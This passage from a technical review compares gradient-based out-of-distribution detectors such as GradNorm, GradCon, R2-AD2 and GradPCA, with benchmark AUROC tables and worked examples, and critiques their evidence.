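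They ran two sets of tests. The first used networks trained on handwritten digits, house numbers or CIFAR-10, with each of the other two datasets as unusual data. The second repeated Huang and colleagues' ImageNet test. The table gives the average AUROCs, with GradNorm and ExGrad computed from last-layer gradients.

| Score | Six small-dataset pairs | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Output concentration alone | 93.5% | 81.6% |
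| Energy alone | 91.0% | 82.7% |
| Feature size × energy | 89.6% | 87.9% |
| GradNorm | 90.6% | 86.4% |
| ExGrad | 92.5% | 69.4% |

On the small datasets, output concentration, the second factor in GradNorm, did better alone than GradNorm in five of the six pairs, so multiplying it by the feature size usually lowered the score. The exception was the CIFAR-10 network with house numbers as unusual data, where GradNorm reached 99.5% and output concentration alone reached 94.8%.

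The features were useful on ImageNet, but feature size times energy, a score not derived from a gradient, beat GradNorm on all four collections. Igoe and colleagues suggest that the output alone is less reliable in larger networks because they are more often confident about unusual images. Changing how they measured feature size raised the average AUROC to 91.7%, although they chose that version using the test images and acknowledge that the comparison is not entirely fair.

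ExGrad's failure on ImageNet may come partly from the cancellation described earlier, since unusual images there tend to have less certain outputs but smaller features. This cannot be the whole explanation, because multiplying by feature size still reduced the AUROC from 79.9% to 74.8% when Igoe and colleagues reversed the output factor so that both factors should be higher for familiar images. The same multiplication raised the AUROC of the highest class probability, which did about equally well on its own, from 79.2% to 82.1%. The researchers could not explain the difference.

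### A test of the feature-extraction hypothesis

These comparisons cover the last layer, but the hypothesis is mainly about earlier layers. Igoe and colleagues point out that a network can fit a single image and its artificial label by shifting its output for that image, without learning features that would work for other images. The gradient from a single image therefore does not necessarily measure whether such features are missing.

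They designed a score called *BatchGrad* to remove this shortcut. It adds one correctly labelled training image from each class to the loss, then measures the gradient norm for the whole set. To reduce this loss, the network would have to fit the new image while still classifying the familiar ones correctly. If gradients detect missing features, the whole network's gradient should now be more useful than the last layer's alone.

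The last layer instead did better than the whole network, with an average AUROC of 92.5% versus 78.7% over the six small-dataset pairs. Igoe and colleagues conclude that the feature-extraction hypothesis does not explain why gradient-based detectors work.

The separate results make this evidence less convincing than the averages suggest:

| Ordinary data | Unusual data | Whole network | Last layer |
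|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Digits | 84.3% | 85.1% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 94.7% | 92.2% |
| Digits | House numbers | 97.4% | 97.5% |
| Digits | CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 50.5% | 92.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Digits | 50.2% | 92.1% |

Almost all of the difference comes from the CIFAR-10 network, where the whole-network score was no better than guessing. For the other two networks, the averages are 92.9% for the whole network and 92.8% for the last layer. The whole-network score may have failed on CIFAR-10 because the added training images had large gradients in the earlier layers, which hid the gradient of the image under test. If so, the result would reflect a fault in the score and would not be evidence about features.

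Even so, whole-network gradients had no advantage on average in the test, contrary to the hypothesis. GradNorm also did no better with them on the small datasets, where its AUROC was 89.2%, compared with 90.6% for the last layer. For ExGrad, the two results were nearly equal.

The algebra proves the stronger result that last-layer gradient norms with these targets add no information beyond the features and probabilities. A true label would add information, but only from the label itself, and calculating the norm would still not require backpropagation.

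The case against using gradients from earlier layers is weaker. These gradients depend on values absent from the last layer's features and output, and adding the layers together may hide a useful signal in one of them. Igoe and colleagues did not rerun Lee and AlRegib's detector, which keeps a separate norm for each layer. In the work on attacked images, Lee and colleagues found that gradient norms in several layers separated attacked images from originals better than the sizes of the layers' activations did. But activation size is a crude basis for comparison, and a better detector might extract the same information directly from the activations. These tests also do not cover methods that use the gradient's direction, which a norm discards.

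### Independent comparisons

In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared about 40 detection methods under common rules. Earlier researchers had often used different datasets, and some had tuned their detectors on the test images. *OpenOOD v1.5* sets aside separate images for tuning. It also divides unusual images into *near* ones, which are hard to tell from ordinary images, and *far* ones, which are easier.

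The table gives near and far AUROCs for three detectors. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Ordinary images | GradNorm | Highest class probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 54.9% / 57.6% | 88.0% / 90.7% | 87.6% / 91.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.1% / 69.1% | 80.3% / 77.8% | 80.9% / 79.8% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 72.8% / 84.3% | 83.3% / 90.1% | 82.5% / 90.9% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 73.0% / 90.3% | 76.0% / 85.2% | 75.9% / 89.5% |

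GradNorm beat both simple scores in only one of the eight comparisons, the one with far images on the full ImageNet. That setting is the closest to the one Huang and colleagues developed it in, and even there GradNorm led energy by less than one percentage point. On CIFAR-10 it was only slightly better than guessing.

GradNorm's average AUROC of 57.6% on CIFAR-10 is surprising because Huang and colleagues had reported 93.1%. Three of the four unusual datasets in their test were also in the far group of *OpenOOD v1.5*, and GradNorm averaged 90.9% on those three. If it had done equally well on them in the later benchmark, its average over the far group's four datasets would have been at least 68%, even with an AUROC of zero on the fourth. The different choice of images therefore cannot explain the lower result. The networks also differed. Huang and colleagues used a 20-layer model, while Zhang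 and colleagues used ResNet-18, which has a different design, and trained it with their own settings.

The feature factor is the likely cause. With ten classes, output concentration ranks images in nearly the same order as the highest class probability, which worked well on these networks. But GradNorm multiplies concentration by feature size, so a small difference in features can reverse that order. If one image's highest probability is 99.9% and the others are equal, its concentration is 1.798. A second image with a highest probability of 95% has a concentration of 1.70, but it would score higher than the first if its features were 6% larger. GradNorm will therefore fail in a network whose features are as large for unusual images as for familiar ones, even if the network's probabilities distinguish them well.

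GradNorm did comparatively better when Zhang and colleagues counted blurred, noisy or restyled pictures of familiar things as ordinary. On the full ImageNet, its AUROC for far images fell from 90.3% to 83.5%, while that of the highest class probability fell from 85.2% to 72.3%. For near images, GradNorm dropped to 62.7% and the highest class probability to 60.8%. Both scores would be hard to use in a monitor that should tolerate a blurred photograph of a dog but flag an unknown animal.

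Zhang and colleagues found no detector that was best on every dataset. Some of the strongest on ImageNet also did much worse with a vision transformer than with the standard ResNet-50. A detector's score on one benchmark is therefore only weak evidence of how it will perform on another model.

### Training recipes and the best detectors in 2026

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, examined how much detection depends on training alone. They ran 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50. All were trained on ImageNet, but with different recipes, such as blending pairs of images or teaching the network to resist attacks.

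GradNorm, the only gradient-based detector in the study, was among the weaker ones. It performed best, or nearly so, on models trained with the original 2016 recipe. Krumpl and colleagues suspect that researchers unintentionally adapted many detectors to this recipe because they usually tested on models that used it. Newer recipes can compress the features and narrow the range of the highest class scores, which makes these values more alike for familiar and unusual images. GradNorm depends on both features and outputs, so these changes could easily make it less accurate.

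Higher classification accuracy did not reliably improve detection. Average AUROC tended to rise with accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the original training recipe, and then declined very slightly. The kind of unusual image accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the pairing of detector and training recipe accounted for 21%, more than the choice of either one alone.

The study also gives a reason to be careful with scores based on the output. The highest class probability separated unusual images from correctly classified ordinary ones with an AUROC of 90.7%, but from misclassified ordinary ones with an AUROC of 67.7%. This score partly measures how difficult an image is to classify, even when the image is ordinary.

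GRAM did not have this weakness, with an AUROC of 89.7% in both cases. It checks which features tend to occur together in many layers of the network and compares the pattern with that in the training data. It came second of the 21 detectors, with an average rank of 6.5 across the 56 models. SCALE, which adjusts the network's internal activations before calculating a score, came first with an average rank of 5.2. Neither uses gradients. GRAM's success suggests that the earlier layers do contain useful information about unfamiliar inputs, but a detector can use it without backpropagation.

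These rankings also depend on how the methods are implemented. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, GRAM had AUROCs of only 61.7% for near images and 79.7% for far images on ImageNet. Krumpl and colleagues used another implementation, which follows the original method more closely and includes the intermediate layers. The low figures in *OpenOOD v1.5* may therefore be due more to its code than to the method.

By 2026, newer methods had mostly superseded the gradient-norm results from 2020 to 2022. Detectors were already performing much better than GradNorm by the time of *OpenOOD v1.5*, where ASH, which removes most of a late layer's activations and simplifies the rest, scored 95.7% on images very different from ImageNet's but only 78.2% on the harder, more similar ones. *DAVIS* (2026), a newer detector that uses the strongest activations and their variance, still describes GradNorm's rule in its original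 direction, with larger gradients indicating familiar inputs. *Catalyst* (2026) reports consistent gains over recent detectors by using more than the averaged features that reach the last layer.

Other researchers now study how to choose a detector. *SABRE* (2026) uses several AI agents to select detectors within a limited budget. Krumpl and colleagues consider the leading detectors from established benchmarks a reasonable choice for models with standard training. For models with newer training recipes or strong regularisation, they recommend either using detectors based on feature distances or statistics such as GRAM's, or testing several detectors on the model itself.

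## Gradients of reconstruction and forecasting losses

The detectors in the previous section needed invented labels because a classifier in use has no true ones, but some other models can get a loss from the input alone. An autoencoder compares its output with the image it received. A forecasting model predicts the later part of a sequence from the earlier part and compares the prediction with what happened. A model that assigns probabilities to whole images can compute its loss from the probability of the image. An engineer can calculate all of these losses for a frozen model as soon as the input arrives. Their gradients measure how well the input fits the patterns in earlier inputs, which is only indirect evidence about whether a classifier or planner will make a mistake on it.

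### GradCon

In their novelty-detection experiments, Kwon and colleagues also trained classifiers on the autoencoder's reconstruction errors. On handwritten digits, these averaged an AUROC of only 23.0%, far worse than guessing, compared with 95.3% for the classifiers trained on gradients. Kwon and colleagues suspect that using noisy images as the unusual examples partly caused the low score, so the comparison probably overstates the advantage of gradients.

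Kwon and colleagues introduced *GradCon* in their paper on anomaly detection. It changes the autoencoder's training and needs neither a second classifier nor substitute anomalies.

1. At each training step, compute the reconstruction error $L$ on ordinary images and its gradient for every layer of the decoder, the half of the network that draws the image.
2. Compare each layer's gradient with the average of all its earlier gradients. The *cosine similarity* is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.
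3. Update the parameters to lower $L$ and raise the average cosine, giving the cosine a weight of 0.03.
4. After training, score a new image $x$ as follows, with $\beta = 0.12$, and flag high scores:

$$\text{score}(x) = L(x) - \beta \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos\bigl(\bar{g}_i,\, g_i(x)\bigr)$$

Here $g_i(x)$ is the image's gradient in decoder layer $i$, $\bar{g}_i$ is the average training gradient, and $n$ is the number of layers. Suppose a decoder has one layer with an average gradient of (3, 4), and two images each have a reconstruction error of 0.05. A gradient of (0.6, 0.8) has a cosine of 1 with the average and a score of −0.07. A gradient of (0.8, −0.6) is just as long but has a cosine of 0, so its score is 0.05. The cosine doesn't depend on the gradient's length, so GradCon detects updates in an unusual direction rather than large ones.

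Kwon and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder on each of CIFAR-10's ten classes and tested whether it could tell that class from the other nine. The table gives AUROCs for three classes and the average for all ten.

| Score | Cars | Trucks | Dogs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error, usual training | 35.3% | 39.0% | 61.3% | 56.4% |
| Reconstruction error, GradCon training | 35.6% | 35.7% | 55.4% | 55.4% |
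| Gradient alignment alone | 61.9% | 70.9% | 59.1% | 66.1% |
| GradCon (error and alignment) | 59.8% | 67.8% | 60.3% | 66.4% |

Cars and trucks account for about 60% of the average improvement from alignment. The autoencoders for these classes reconstructed other objects *better* than the ones they had learned, perhaps because the other pictures contained less detail. Alignment corrected this, but it did slightly worse than the plain error for birds, cats and dogs. Traffic signs in rain also seem to have been reconstructed better than clear ones. Alignment's average AUROC there was 61 percentage points above that of the plain error, which is possible only if the plain error scored below 39% and so tended to be lower for rainy signs than for clear ones.

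GradCon did slightly better than the best rival on CIFAR-10 (66.4% against 65.7%) and slightly worse on handwritten digits (97.3% against 97.5%). It had only 231,000 parameters, while three of its rivals had 6 to 14 million. But Kwon and colleagues did not report how well alignment works in an autoencoder trained in the usual way, so there is no evidence that an engineer could add alignment to an existing model. Dauncey and colleagues give a reason to doubt it, since the gradients of ordinary inputs to a fully trained model average out to about zero and so should point in widely varying directions.

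### R2-AD2

Schulze, Sperl and colleagues (2022), in *R2-AD2*, use a second network to find the pattern in an autoencoder's gradients. They train the autoencoder on ordinary data and save copies of it after 10, 15 and 20 passes. For every input, they compute the full gradient in all three copies. The second network, a recurrent network that processes a sequence step by step, takes the three gradients in order and outputs a score between 0 and 1.

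The recurrent network learns from ordinary examples, random noise and up to 100 known anomalies. Schulze and colleagues tested it on ten datasets, including card payments, network traffic and images. For seven of these, they also tested it on types of anomaly that were absent from its training. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Method | Uses known anomalies | Known types | Includes new types |
|---|---|---|---|
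| R2-AD2 (raw gradients) | Yes | 93% | 87% |
| DevNet (distances) | Yes | 92% | 83% |
| A³ (hidden activations) | Yes | 86% | 78% |
| Autoencoder's reconstruction error | No | 83% | 80% |
| GradCon | No | 75% | 72% |

R2-AD2's lead over DevNet on known types was too small to rule out chance. Its lead over A³ is more interesting, because A³ has a similar design but reads the values inside one autoencoder instead of gradients. However, when Schulze and colleagues gave R2-AD2 a gradient from only one copy, its AUROC fell by about 6%. That would leave it at roughly 87%, close to A³, so much of the advantage may come from comparing several stages of training. (The single-copy version also had no recurrent layers, which may have contributed to the drop.)

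GradCon's earlier advantage over reconstruction error did not carry over to most other kinds of data. Plain reconstruction error beat it on eight of the ten datasets, and on one set of network intrusions GradCon scored 45% against 84% for reconstruction error. Schulze and colleagues used the same training settings for all methods where they could, which may not have suited GradCon.

R2-AD2 would be hard to use with a large model. The first layer of its recurrent network has 1,000 units, each with four weights for every entry of the gradient. The layer therefore needs 40 million weights for an autoencoder with 10,000 parameters, and would need 4 trillion for a model with a billion parameters. R2-AD2's success, like that of Lee and AlRegib's detector, does not show that anomalies have larger gradients.

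### Forecasting the past

A self-driving car has to predict where nearby vehicles will go, but it can't check its predictions against their true paths until it is too late for a warning. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) therefore tests the model on movements it has already observed.

1. Take a vehicle's path over the last few seconds and cut it in half.
2. Stretch each half by interpolation to the length that the car's existing prediction network requires.
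3. Pass the first half, together with the surrounding scene, through the frozen encoder of that network.
4. Use a new decoder, trained on ordinary driving, to forecast the second half. Its output is a set of possible paths, each with a probability and a spread.
5. Compute the loss, which is the negative log-probability density of the path that the vehicle actually took.
6. Compute the gradient of this loss for the numbers entering the decoder's last layer. The L2 norm of this gradient is the score.

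The paper calls this a last-layer gradient, but it is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features. It measures how sensitive the loss is to changes in the features, not how far a learning step would move the weights.

De Vita and colleagues tested the method on Shifts, a dataset of real driving in which the test scenes include new cities, rain, sleet and snow. The score reached an AUROC of 71.0%, compared with 56.8% for the best earlier method. They also compared different gradients and tried two alternative training tasks, reconstructing the whole path with an autoencoder and filling in randomly hidden points with a masked autoencoder.

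| Score | Forecasting the second half | Autoencoder | Masked autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loss itself | 51.0% | 50.0% | 49.0% |
| Gradient for all parameters | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.5% |
| Gradient for the encoder's output | 60.2% | 56.3% | 56.1% |
| Gradient for the last layer's input | 71.3% | 50.6% | 50.5% |

The loss was useless for all three tasks, and most of the gradients did better. But only the results in the row for all parameters show whether unusual inputs require large updates, and they are just 7 to 9 points better than guessing. The 71% result comes from one layer on one task, and the same layer was useless in both autoencoders.

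De Vita and colleagues trained the detector on 10,000 collision-free episodes in a driving simulator, then tested it on 1,000 safe episodes and 1,000 that ended in a crash, taking the score one second before impact. At intersections, the detector's AUROC was 96.1%, compared with 64.3% for the autoencoder and 67.9% for isolation forest, a standard anomaly detector. At roundabouts it was 95.8%, compared with 91.1% for isolation forest. Merging was too easy to show a difference between the methods, as the gradient score and both autoencoders reached 99.9%. Each score took about 3 milliseconds to compute, which is fast enough for a car that updates its plans ten times a second.

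These figures show that the score can give an early warning in a simulator. It is unclear whether the gradient was necessary, because De Vita and colleagues did not report the forecasting loss for the simulator. A vehicle one second from a crash may be moving abruptly enough that a simpler forecasting check would also detect it.

### A reversed direction on Argoverse

For a third test, De Vita and colleagues removed one kind of movement at a time from Argoverse, another dataset of real driving, and treated that kind as unusual. The AUROC was 71.3% for right turns, 70.3% for left turns and 79.2% for fast vehicles. The best results from three standard detectors were 61.0%, 55.2% and 70.8%. (The fast vehicles were those whose top speed exceeded the median, so measuring speed directly would have found most of them.)

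Here, though, the unusual paths often had smaller gradients than the ordinary ones. De Vita and colleagues suggest that training had not converged. Removing so many paths left the loss high at the end of training, and the results varied more between runs than on the other datasets. Incomplete training would undermine the assumption that familiar inputs need only small corrections. They did not test this explanation, for instance by training for longer.

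The reported AUROCs are hard to reconcile with smaller gradients for unusual inputs unless De Vita and colleagues reversed the score for this dataset, which they do not mention. If they did, a monitor that always treats large gradients as a sign of unusual inputs would have had AUROCs of 28.7%, 29.7% and 20.8%. Such a monitor would be worse than none, since most of its alarms would be for ordinary traffic. An operator needs examples of unusual inputs to decide whether to flag large or small gradients, but future unusual inputs may not resemble those examples. Flagging both very large and very small gradients avoids this decision, but it divides the allowed false alarms between the two.

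*Forecasting the Past* also cites GradNorm as evidence that unfamiliar inputs have larger gradients, when Huang and colleagues found the opposite.

### Why a gradient can separate cases that its loss cannot

It seems odd that a gradient can detect unusual inputs when the loss it is computed from does no better than guessing. De Vita and colleagues say that the gradient captures how strongly the features would have to change to fit the input. This describes what the gradient measures but does not explain why the loss fails to separate unusual inputs from normal ones.

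One possible reason lies in the form of their loss. For a single predicted position $\mu$ with spread $\sigma$ and error $e$, leaving out a constant, the loss and its gradient are

$$L = \ln \sigma + \frac{e^2}{2\sigma^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \mu} = \frac{e}{\sigma^2}$$

The loss combines the decoder's uncertainty, $\ln \sigma$, with a penalty for missing the target. A confident forecast that misses by a little can therefore have the same loss as a vague one that misses by more. The gradient treats them very differently:

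| Path | Error | Spread | Loss | Gradient size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 m | 1 m | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Unusual, decoder too confident | 0.41 m | 0.2 m | 0.49 | 10.3 |
| Unusual, decoder suitably unsure | 3 m | 3 m | 1.60 | 0.33 |

The overconfident case resembles Shifts, where the gradient separated inputs but the loss did not. The unsure case, whose gradient is only a third of the ordinary one, resembles Argoverse. If so, whether unfamiliar paths give larger or smaller gradients would depend on whether the decoder becomes less certain about them. This is only a guess because De Vita and colleagues do not report the predicted spreads, but anyone with the model could check it.

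Even with a simple squared error, inputs with the same loss can have different feature gradients. Suppose a last layer produces two outputs by adding the same feature to both. Errors of (1, 1) and (1, −1) give the same loss, but changing the feature would correct only the first pair, so the gradient for the feature is 2 for the first pair and 0 for the second. The feature gradient can therefore be small for errors that no change in the features could correct, such as random jitter, and large for systematic errors. The gradient for the layer's weights would have the same norm in both cases, so feature and parameter gradients can rank inputs quite differently.

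### Generative models and the likelihood failure

An image's *likelihood* is the probability density that a generative model gives it. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that a model can give unfamiliar images higher likelihoods than it gives images like its training data, although one would expect the reverse.

Glow is a generative model that calculates likelihoods exactly. After training on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, it gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 photographs. The house numbers averaged 2.39 bits per dimension and the photographs 3.46, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the model gave a typical house number a density about $2^{3300}$ times as high. A model trained on clothing similarly gave higher likelihoods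 to handwritten digits, and two other kinds of generative model behaved the same way. The problem was present throughout training, so stopping early did not prevent it. A model trained on house numbers, however, did not give higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10.

*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes the failure to the difference between density and probability in high dimensions. If an image consists of 3,072 independent numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the all-zero image has the highest density, but nearly all sampled images have a squared length close to 3,072. These samples lie in a thin shell called the *typical set*. The typicality test therefore flags inputs whose likelihood is either unusually high or unusually low.

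Likelihood also depends on how a computer stores the image. Dauncey and colleagues converted 20 CIFAR-10 photographs from red-green-blue values to hue, saturation and brightness, which changed the result by 0.18 to 1.76 bits per dimension, depending on the photograph. The gap between photographs and house numbers was only 1.07, so a change of colour format could alter which images look unusual. They proved that gradients with respect to the parameters do not have this problem. If $t = T(x)$ is the same image in another format, then

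$$\log p_\theta(t) = \log p_\theta(x) - \log\left|\frac{\partial T}{\partial x}\right|$$

The last term does not contain the parameters $\theta$, so it disappears from the gradient. This is a third way for a gradient to separate images that the loss fails to separate, and the only one of the three with a proof.

### Layer-wise gradient norms

Dauncey and colleagues' method of giving each layer its own scale is an approximation to the Fisher-scaled score. They looked at samples of entries from the Fisher matrix and found that those on the diagonal were on average about five times as large as the others. This led them to replace each layer's block of the matrix with a single number. For each layer $j$, the method takes the logarithm of the squared L2 norm of the log-likelihood's gradient, $\log f_j$, and compares it with its mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ on ordinary images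 held back from training. High scores suggest unusual images:

$$S(x) = \sum_j \frac{(\log f_j(x) - \mu_j)^2}{2\sigma_j^2}$$

The formula leaves out a constant that is the same for every image. Because the square treats unusually small and large gradients alike, an operator would not need to know in advance which of the two to expect from a dataset like Argoverse. The formula also treats the layers as independent, which is roughly true for distant layers but not for neighbouring ones.

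Averaging their results over all 20 dataset pairings gives these AUROCs:

| Model and test | Gradient norms | Typicality test |
|---|---|---|
| Glow, one image | 85.2% | 72.6% |
| Glow, five images together | 96.9% | 84.5% |
| Diffusion model, one image | 72.6% | 70.4% |
| Diffusion model, five images together | 87.9% | 81.3% |

Using gradients has a clear advantage for Glow but only a small one for single images in the diffusion model, which generates images by learning to remove noise. Dauncey and colleagues suggest that this may be because Glow has about five times as many layers to compare. On the best-known example of the likelihood failure, with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and house numbers as the unusual data, the diffusion model's gradients reached only 55.7%, compared with 90.1% for the typicality test. Testing five images together helps a great deal, but a monitor would need five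 consecutive inputs from the same unusual source.

Some low scores may reflect the test itself, since Dauncey and colleagues question whether a model trained on varied photographs should reject other photographs. A poor model is a more serious problem. With an autoencoder-based generator that produced incoherent pictures, they obtained AUROCs between 43% and 67% for single images, and they conclude that detection depends mainly on how well the model has captured its data.

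*OOD Detection with immature Models* (Montazeran and Köthe, 2025) complicates that conclusion. Using the same layer-wise norms, it found that partly trained Glow models usually detected unusual images as well as fully trained ones, and often better. On complex photographs, the gap between ordinary and unusual gradients was wide enough for detection early in training and kept widening. On simpler images such as house numbers, the gap could shrink late in training until the two groups overlapped. These results fit poorly with the usual argument that gradients reveal unfamiliar inputs because training has flattened the loss around familiar ones. They also mean that incomplete training alone cannot explain the reversal on Argoverse, although the models and scores are different.

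### Combining likelihood and gradient

Bergamin and colleagues use the bell-curve example to explain why neither likelihood nor gradient is enough on its own. If the model's only parameters are the means of the 3,072 numbers, an image's Fisher-scaled score is its squared length. The all-zero image scores zero, so a rule that flags only large gradients misses it, while the typicality test catches it easily. But the typicality test misses a pair of identical images of typical length because their likelihoods look normal, while their gradients add up to a score of about 12,300 instead of the usual 6,100 for a pair.

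They therefore convert each test's result to a p-value, the share of ordinary data with a result at least as extreme, and combine the two:

$$X^2 = -2\,(\ln p_{\text{likelihood}} + \ln p_{\text{gradient}})$$

A p-value of 0.5 from one test and 0.001 from the other gives a total of 15.2, while 0.5 from both gives 2.8, so one very small p-value is enough to raise the total. Bergamin and colleagues found the combination more accurate overall than either test alone. The gradient takes the most computation, because they had to calculate it for one image at a time.

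Some newer detectors for diffusion models use a gradient but don't measure a parameter update. *SCOPED* (2025) holds the model's parameters fixed, takes the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the *image*, and divides its squared length by the local curvature. In the bell-curve example, this ratio is the squared length divided by 3,072, so it is close to 1 for typical images and 0 for the all-zero image.

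## Gradient direction and curvature

A norm measures only a gradient's length, so two gradients of equal length get the same score even if they point in different directions. Suppose a network has two parameters and its training gradients, such as (2, 2), (−3, −3) and (1, 1), all lie along one diagonal. Two new inputs have the gradients (3, 3) and (3, −3), which both have an L1 norm of 6 and an L2 norm of about 4.24. But (3, 3) changes both parameters equally, as the training gradients did, while (3, −3) changes them in opposite directions, which never happened in training.

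The gradients (3, 3) and (3, −3) have the same norm, 4.24, but different projections onto the diagonal, which is the usual direction. The projection of (3, 3) has a length of 4.24, and the projection of (3, −3) has a length of 0. The share of the gradient that lies along the usual direction is therefore 1 for (3, 3) and 0 for (3, −3). This share doesn't depend on the gradient's length, so (30, 30) also has a share of 1, although it is ten times as long as the other two.

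GradCon compares each gradient with a single average direction. That would fail here because the three training gradients add up to zero, so their average has no direction. A line through the origin describes them well, since it can pass through both (2, 2) and (−3, −3).

### Projecting onto the usual directions

In a real network, the training gradients spread over many directions, but some matter far more than others. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions along which a set of vectors varies most. These directions form a *subspace*, which corresponds to the diagonal in the example. *Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses this subspace to reduce a gradient with millions of entries to a few hundred numbers.

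1. Compute the gradient of the energy, $-\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$, for all parameters. The energy depends only on the class scores, so it needs no target.
2. Subtract the average training gradient and divide each entry by its usual size.
3. Project the result onto a subspace. This is either the leading principal components of the training gradients or, more cheaply, the space spanned by the average gradient of each class.
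4. Give the projected numbers to an existing detector in place of the features. For example, KNN measures the distance to the $k$-th nearest training example.

One study tested how well 200 directions describe the gradients of ResNet-18, which has 11 million parameters, after training on CIFAR-10. The part of the gradient outside the subspace spanned by these directions was on average 8% as long as the whole gradient for new CIFAR-10 images and 87% as long for images of house numbers, so ordinary and unusual inputs can differ clearly in gradient direction.

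The difference did not produce a large lead over other detectors. With KNN, the projected gradients had an average FPR95 of 21.6% on four collections of unusual images, compared with 27.6% for KNN on ordinary features. But BATS, which limits extreme feature values and uses no gradients, reached 21.7%. Finding the 200 directions took 14 hours. Using the class averages instead took less than half a minute but raised the FPR95 to 39.1%.

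Wu and colleagues report a much larger gain on ImageNet. Their best result for gradients alone used ReAct, a detector that caps unusually large values. The table gives its FPR95 with ResNet-50.

| Unusual images | ReAct on features | ReAct on gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Plants and animals | 19.5% | 19.9% |
| Scenes (SUN) | 24.1% | 45.3% |
| Scenes (Places) | 33.5% | 0.0% |
| Textures | 45.7% | 26.9% |
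| Average | 30.7% | 23.0% |

The whole improvement in the average comes from Places. Without it, the averages are 29.8% for features and 30.7% for gradients. A perfect score on Places is strange, because SUN contains the same sort of picture and gradients did much worse than features there. On three other networks, the same method's FPR95 on Places was between 37% and 57%. Something other than the content of the pictures, such as how the files were prepared, may have given them away, though Wu and colleagues take the result as a real difference in gradients. (Their abstract reports an even larger gain, 11 points, which comes from combining features with gradients.)

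The results on those three networks are better evidence. On each network, the best gradient-based version had an FPR95 about 5 to 7 points lower than the best feature-based one. Even this comparison gives gradients a slight advantage, because all the gradient versions except the KNN one used an extra linear layer trained on labelled training gradients. The feature versions kept the classifier's original last layer.

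GradOrth, which Behpour and colleagues published in the same year, finds its subspace from the last layer's inputs. It projects the last layer's gradient onto the usual directions of the training features and treats a short projection as a sign of an unusual input. The projected gradient has the length

$$\|\mathcal{P}h\|_2 \cdot \|p - t\|_2$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the projection. This is the last-layer product formula again, except that it counts only the part of the features $h$ that lies in the usual subspace.

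### GradPCA and the neural tangent kernel

Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *GradPCA*, give a reason to expect gradients to stay in a small subspace. It relies on the *neural tangent kernel*, a table with one row and one column for every training example. Each entry is the dot product of two gradients of the network's output, one for each example:

$$\Theta_{ij} = \nabla f(x_i) \cdot \nabla f(x_j)$$

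The entry $\Theta_{ij}$ describes how much learning from one example affects the output for another. If a small learning step raises the output for $x_j$ by moving the parameters along its gradient, the output for $x_i$ changes in proportion to $\Theta_{ij}$. For the gradients (3, 3) and (2, 2), the entry is 12, so the two examples affect each other strongly. For (3, 3) and (3, −3), it is 0, so learning from one example leaves the output for the other unchanged.

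In well-trained classifiers, the entries tend to be large for two images of the same class and small for images of different classes. This pattern, called *alignment*, means that the gradients of one class point in similar directions, so a classifier with $C$ classes has roughly $C$ usual directions. GradPCA can therefore find these directions from each class's average gradient alone.

1. For each class, average the gradients of the network's output over the training images. By default, GradPCA uses only the parameters of the last hidden layer.
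2. Subtract the overall average, then find the principal components of the $C$ class averages. This requires a table of only $C \times C$ numbers.
3. For a new image, compute the gradient, subtract the overall average, and find what share of its length lies in the subspace.
4. Flag the image if the share is low.

The gradient here is of the output rather than a loss, which avoids the difficulty that GradCon's alignment score may have with fully trained models.

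Seleznova and colleagues also prove a guarantee. If the usual gradients lie exactly in a subspace, any input whose gradient has a part outside it must be out-of-distribution. (The reverse does not hold, since an unusual input can have a gradient inside the subspace.) When the subspace is only approximate, the input is certain to be unusual if the squared share falls below

$$1 - \frac{2\epsilon}{\lambda - \epsilon}$$

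where $\epsilon$ is the error in the estimated covariance matrix of the gradients and $\lambda$ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the true one. If $\epsilon$ is a tenth of $\lambda$, the limit is 0.78. If $\epsilon$ reaches a third of $\lambda$, the limit is zero and the guarantee covers nothing.

Wu and colleagues' measurements suggest that the approximation can be poor. For CIFAR-10 images, the part of the gradient outside the ten class averages was about two thirds as long as the whole gradient, even on the training data. They used the gradient of the energy with respect to all parameters, so the figure may be lower for GradPCA's last hidden layer. Still, the guarantee is better read as an explanation of why the method could work than as evidence that a particular alarm is correct.

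Seleznova and colleagues compared GradPCA with other detectors on public networks, some *pretrained* on a larger, more general set of images and others trained only on the dataset in question. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Ordinary images and network | GradPCA | GradOrth | Wu and colleagues' method | Strongest non-gradient rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, pretrained | 94.0% | 92.9% | 87.9% | 95.4% (kernel PCA) |
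| ImageNet, pretrained | 82.1% | 66.1% | 73.6% | 78.8% (kernel PCA) |
| ImageNet, not pretrained | 90.2% | 90.3% | 78.0% | 91.7% (DICE) |

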